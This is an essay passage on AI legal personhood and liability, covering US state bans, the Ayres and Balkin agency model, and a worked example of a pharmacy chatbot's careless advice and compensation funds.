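Some American states have ruled out legal personality for AI in advance. A 2022 Idaho law provides that artificial intelligence "shall not be granted personhood", and applies the same rule to animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". A 2024 Utah law forbids government bodies to grant AI legal personality or recognise it. Tony Rost, in The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), also counts North Dakota among these states, but Liebman explains that its legislators removed the ban from their bill before passing it and enacted only a general definition of "person".

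Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. Its sponsor had said that AI should have no more rights "than a hammer would", according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood*. In late June, Rost listed further bills pending in Ohio, Tennessee, South Carolina, Washington and Missouri. A court challenge to Utah's law was also pending. According to Strohacker's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025), Ohio's bill would prevent AI systems from owning property, running a business, marrying or bearing liability.

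Rost objects that these laws close the question permanently while the science of AI consciousness is unsettled, and suggests that they should expire after ten years unless legislators renew them. The laws aren't permanent, since a legislature can repeal them, but an expiry date would force it to reconsider them. His objection also concerns consciousness more than compensation, and a chatbot can't pay a hospital bill whether or not it has feelings.

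The sponsor of the Oklahoma bill also wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI". A ban on AI personhood stops a pharmacy from telling a customer to sue the chatbot, but it doesn't make the pharmacy liable. If the law requires the customer to prove carelessness and nobody was careless, she gets no compensation with or without the ban.

### Risky agents without intentions

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, offer an alternative to both personhood and doing nothing. They treat an AI system as something like an agent who acts for other people and creates risks but has no intentions. The people and companies behind it are the ones who bear the liability, in three main ways:

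- A business that uses an AI system to act for it answers for what the system does, as it would for a human agent.
- A company that designs, trains or supervises a system carelessly is liable for the harm that results.
- A company that offers a system for others to use must make it reasonably safe for ordinary use.

The courts would judge these people by objective standards, such as what a reasonable person would have done, rather than by what anyone intended. Where a rule requires intent, the law could presume that the system intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions.

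Ayres and Balkin think the usual reasons for considering a defendant's state of mind don't apply to AI. In the United States, for example, a public figure who sues for defamation must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Without this rule, people might keep quiet about public matters for fear of making an honest mistake. A chatbot doesn't have this fear, but a developer liable for its mistakes does, and may make it refuse to discuss public figures at all. Ayres and Balkin reply that readers' interest in receiving information doesn't normally lower the standard a speaker must meet. This addresses the legal objection better than the practical risk that developers will restrict their chatbots.

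For the customer, the most useful part of their proposal is the principle that nobody should get "a reduced duty of care by substituting an AI agent for a human agent". A court could apply this by asking whether the pharmacy tested its chatbot reasonably, in which case the pharmacy that replaced its staff still saves its 100,000. Or it could ask whether the answer would have been careless coming from a pharmacist, in which case the pharmacy pays exactly as it did before. Only the second test carries out the principle fully, and it is effectively the same as Lim and Morgan's vicarious liability.

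The presumption about intention needs more caution. The pharmacy can foresee that its chatbot will give some false answers. If a court presumed that the chatbot intended them and attributed this intention to the pharmacy, an ordinary mistake could become fraud. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, are more selective, proposing a list of factors for deciding when a particular legal rule should treat a system's conduct as intentional. As Jones Walker explains, they think the law can settle who answers for a system's conduct without changing the system's legal status.

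### A fund of 50,000 and a loss of 100,000

Suppose that the pharmacy's chatbot becomes a legal person with 50,000 in its account, that the customer loses 100,000, and that a court finds the chatbot's answer careless. What she recovers depends on who else is liable:

| Who is liable | Fund pays | Pharmacy pays | Customer bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot alone | 50,000 | 0 | 50,000 |
| The chatbot, and the pharmacy for the rest | 50,000 | 50,000 | 0 |
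| The pharmacy alone, with no fund | 0 | 100,000 | 0 |

If the chatbot alone is liable, half of her loss goes unpaid. If a second customer suffers the same injury, they get 25,000 each, or the first to sue takes all 50,000. In the other two rows the customer gets the full amount, and the pharmacy pays the same in both if it put up the 50,000.

A cap on liability also weakens the pharmacy's reason to prevent injuries. Suppose injuries cost two customers 100,000 each every year, and sending doubtful questions to a pharmacist would prevent both injuries for 80,000. A pharmacy liable for all the harm would spend the 80,000. If it only had to refill a 50,000 fund once a year, it would save 30,000 by letting the injuries happen, and its customers would bear the remaining 150,000 of the losses.

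*How to Count AIs* nevertheless favours limited liability for the owners of A-corps, because the owners of companies have it. Limited liability protects shareholders from a company's debts, but it doesn't normally excuse people from liability for their own carelessness. If the same were true of A-corps, the customer could still sue the pharmacy for failing to test its chatbot. A law that barred that claim would give the pharmacy more protection than shareholders have.

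The fund would help her most if nobody at either company had been careless. In a legal system that requires proof of carelessness, she would then get 50,000 instead of nothing. It would also help if both companies were bankrupt, provided that their creditors couldn't touch the fund. But a legislature could achieve the same by making the pharmacy buy insurance. England requires drivers to have insurance against injuring other people without making their cars legal persons. And if English law did make the chatbot a person with its own duty of care, courts might hold the pharmacy vicariously liable for it, so the customer would again be claiming the full 100,000 from the pharmacy.

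A system with no owner is a harder case. Its owner might have died, or someone might have set it up to act on its own behalf. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes refusing to register any system whose ownership is unclear, and letting a system's credentials expire if it loses its owner, so that other systems would stop dealing with it. The paper leaves open whether the law should ever recognise such a system as a person. Expired credentials don't compensate anyone the system has already injured, so that person might only be able to claim from a fund set aside in advance.

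### Legal persons and moral responsibility

A legal person need not be morally responsible for what it does. New Zealand's river is a legal person, but nobody thinks it does wrong when it floods. A company with no staff and one bank account is as much a legal person as a large manufacturer, though it lacks the committees and procedures that led List to think groups can be morally responsible. Registering the chatbot as a legal person would give it an account and a name that people could use in court, but would not change its ability to understand or care about the customer.

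Moral responsibility doesn't require legal personality either. Under Roman law, slaves couldn't own property or ordinarily sue, though they were as capable of right and wrong as their owners. A master could let a slave trade with a fund called a *peculium*, which still belonged to the master, and the slave's creditors could sue the master for up to its value. Roman law could therefore limit liability to the value of a fund without making the slave who traded with it a legal person.

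If a future chatbot cared about the people it advised and kept its commitments, it might owe the customer a sincere apology even if it owned nothing and the pharmacy paid the whole 100,000. Legislators might then want to give the chatbot rights for its own sake, but they wouldn't need to do that to compensate the customer. If today's chatbot had 50,000 in its name and a court gave that money to the customer, the chatbot wouldn't have made amends, because it would have given up nothing it cared about.
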